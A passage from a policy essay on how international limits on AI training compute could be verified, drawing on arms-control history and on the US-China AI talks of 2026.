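The third difference is speed. The authors estimate that AI goes through a cycle of change every 6 to 24 months, while the procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have stayed largely the same since 1997. The convention's new rules on Novichoks came into force 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning, enough time for one to four cycles in AI.

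Critics of the nuclear analogy also object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying the history, but a weaker defence of copying the institutions, as proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often do.

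Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Their buildings and chips are easy to see, as silos are, but the work inside can be as hard to classify as the work of a vaccine plant. The record of biological verification may therefore be a better guide than that of missile treaties to what inspectors would face inside.

### A limit that goes out of date

Compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, starting from a run exactly at the 10²⁴ threshold.

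| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

After three years the limit is 27 times too high to prevent the ability it was meant to prevent. The proposal's lower threshold helps, because a run large enough to produce that ability would still be subject to monitoring for a little over four years. But 16 chips are allowed outside monitored facilities, and by the third year they could complete such a run in under two months. These results depend heavily on how fast the compute needed is assumed to fall. If it only halved each year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

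The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, which cut the electricity needed for enrichment about fiftyfold, had a similar effect on nuclear inspectors. Governments took more than 30 years to respond with the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years.

The comparison with arms control fails in several places, some of which make AI look harder to verify. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did before centrifuges, so inspectors can still count the material. In AI, the computing power that inspectors would count shrinks as training methods improve. A better method can also spread through a published paper, and a thief can copy a finished model without anything going missing.

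AI is easier to verify in other ways. Kemp argues that nearly any country could now build basic centrifuges, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Better methods also help the developers with the most compute, so the most capable models may still come from very large training runs. A fixed limit on training compute could then still give warning of new abilities at the frontier, even after developers could reach older ones while staying under it.

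Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds, and would also restrict research into better training methods. A lower threshold would bring many more harmless projects under inspection. The research restriction would be far harder to verify than the limit on compute, because a few people can develop an idea with little equipment. Scher and colleagues propose to enforce it through interviews and whistleblowers, so verifying it would be about as hard as verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

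Limits on training also miss abilities developers add afterwards. Daley points out that some models become more capable when they use more compute to answer each question, without a new training run. He regards a compute limit as a temporary warning sign that governments would have to revise.

### Can joint testing go faster?

Nuclear monitoring improved most when violations left lasting traces, governments paid for research, rivals tested methods together, and inspectors had access to sites. AI meets the first condition only partly. A data centre stands for years, but operators reuse the chips for other work when a training run ends. Inspectors found uranium particles in a Tehran workshop after Iran had renovated it, and seismologists could re-examine a 2020 recording in 2026. The chips would hold no comparable evidence of a past training run, so inspectors would have to rely on trustworthy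 logs or copies of the model kept at the time. AI monitoring therefore has to be running before a violation happens.

The early test-ban talks led to Project VELA, which funded verification research. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that AI verification still needed research funding, pilot projects and organised attempts to defeat its designs.

Joint trials took longest in the nuclear case. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban network. AI cycles last 6 to 24 months, so a similar effort would span 10 to 40 of them. Daley instead wants short rounds of testing in which companies, agencies and scientists measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The first rounds might be separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

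Some of the work of developing verification methods could go faster for AI than it did for nuclear testing. Seismologists had to wait for earthquakes and nuclear tests, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring network had only six North Korean tests to detect in 11 years. AI researchers can stage a violation in a test data centre whenever they like. If a method catches 59 staged violations in a row, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of violations of that kind. For small computing jobs, such a trial might take days.

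Hardware would take longer, because manufacturers have to redesign chips and customers have to replace old ones. Like the practice visits to vaccine plants, the trials might also mislead, because a staged AI violation tests only the tricks its designers thought of. Governments would then need time to trust the results, as they did even with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

### Washington and Beijing

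Access depends above all on the United States and China. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would discuss risks and benefits, create a channel to communicate about AI incidents, and hold the next round of talks in November.

Trump ruled out much more than that. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Daley expects this attitude from a country that thinks its lead might last, since monitoring would mainly help the side that is behind. Hatz cites a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

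Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting accidents but no broader controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support.

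Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the November talks would lead the two countries to set up the incident channel and also share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Common tests would help verification, because inspectors cannot check a model against a standard that the parties have not agreed on.

Meanwhile, the politics were getting worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Export controls could make chips easier to count by keeping them in fewer countries, but they also give China a reason to see any American plan for tracking chips as a way to preserve the American lead.

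The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published on 24 November, notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement.

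Press accounts up to that date describe no agreed way of verifying anything. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. Counting chips would not help. The incident channel is more promising as a first step of the kind Baker recommends, since it would require both governments to collect reports from their companies, although each side would learn only what the other chose to report. The United States and Russia kept announcing missile launches to each other after New START's inspections and data exchanges had stopped, so a modest channel can survive bad relations.
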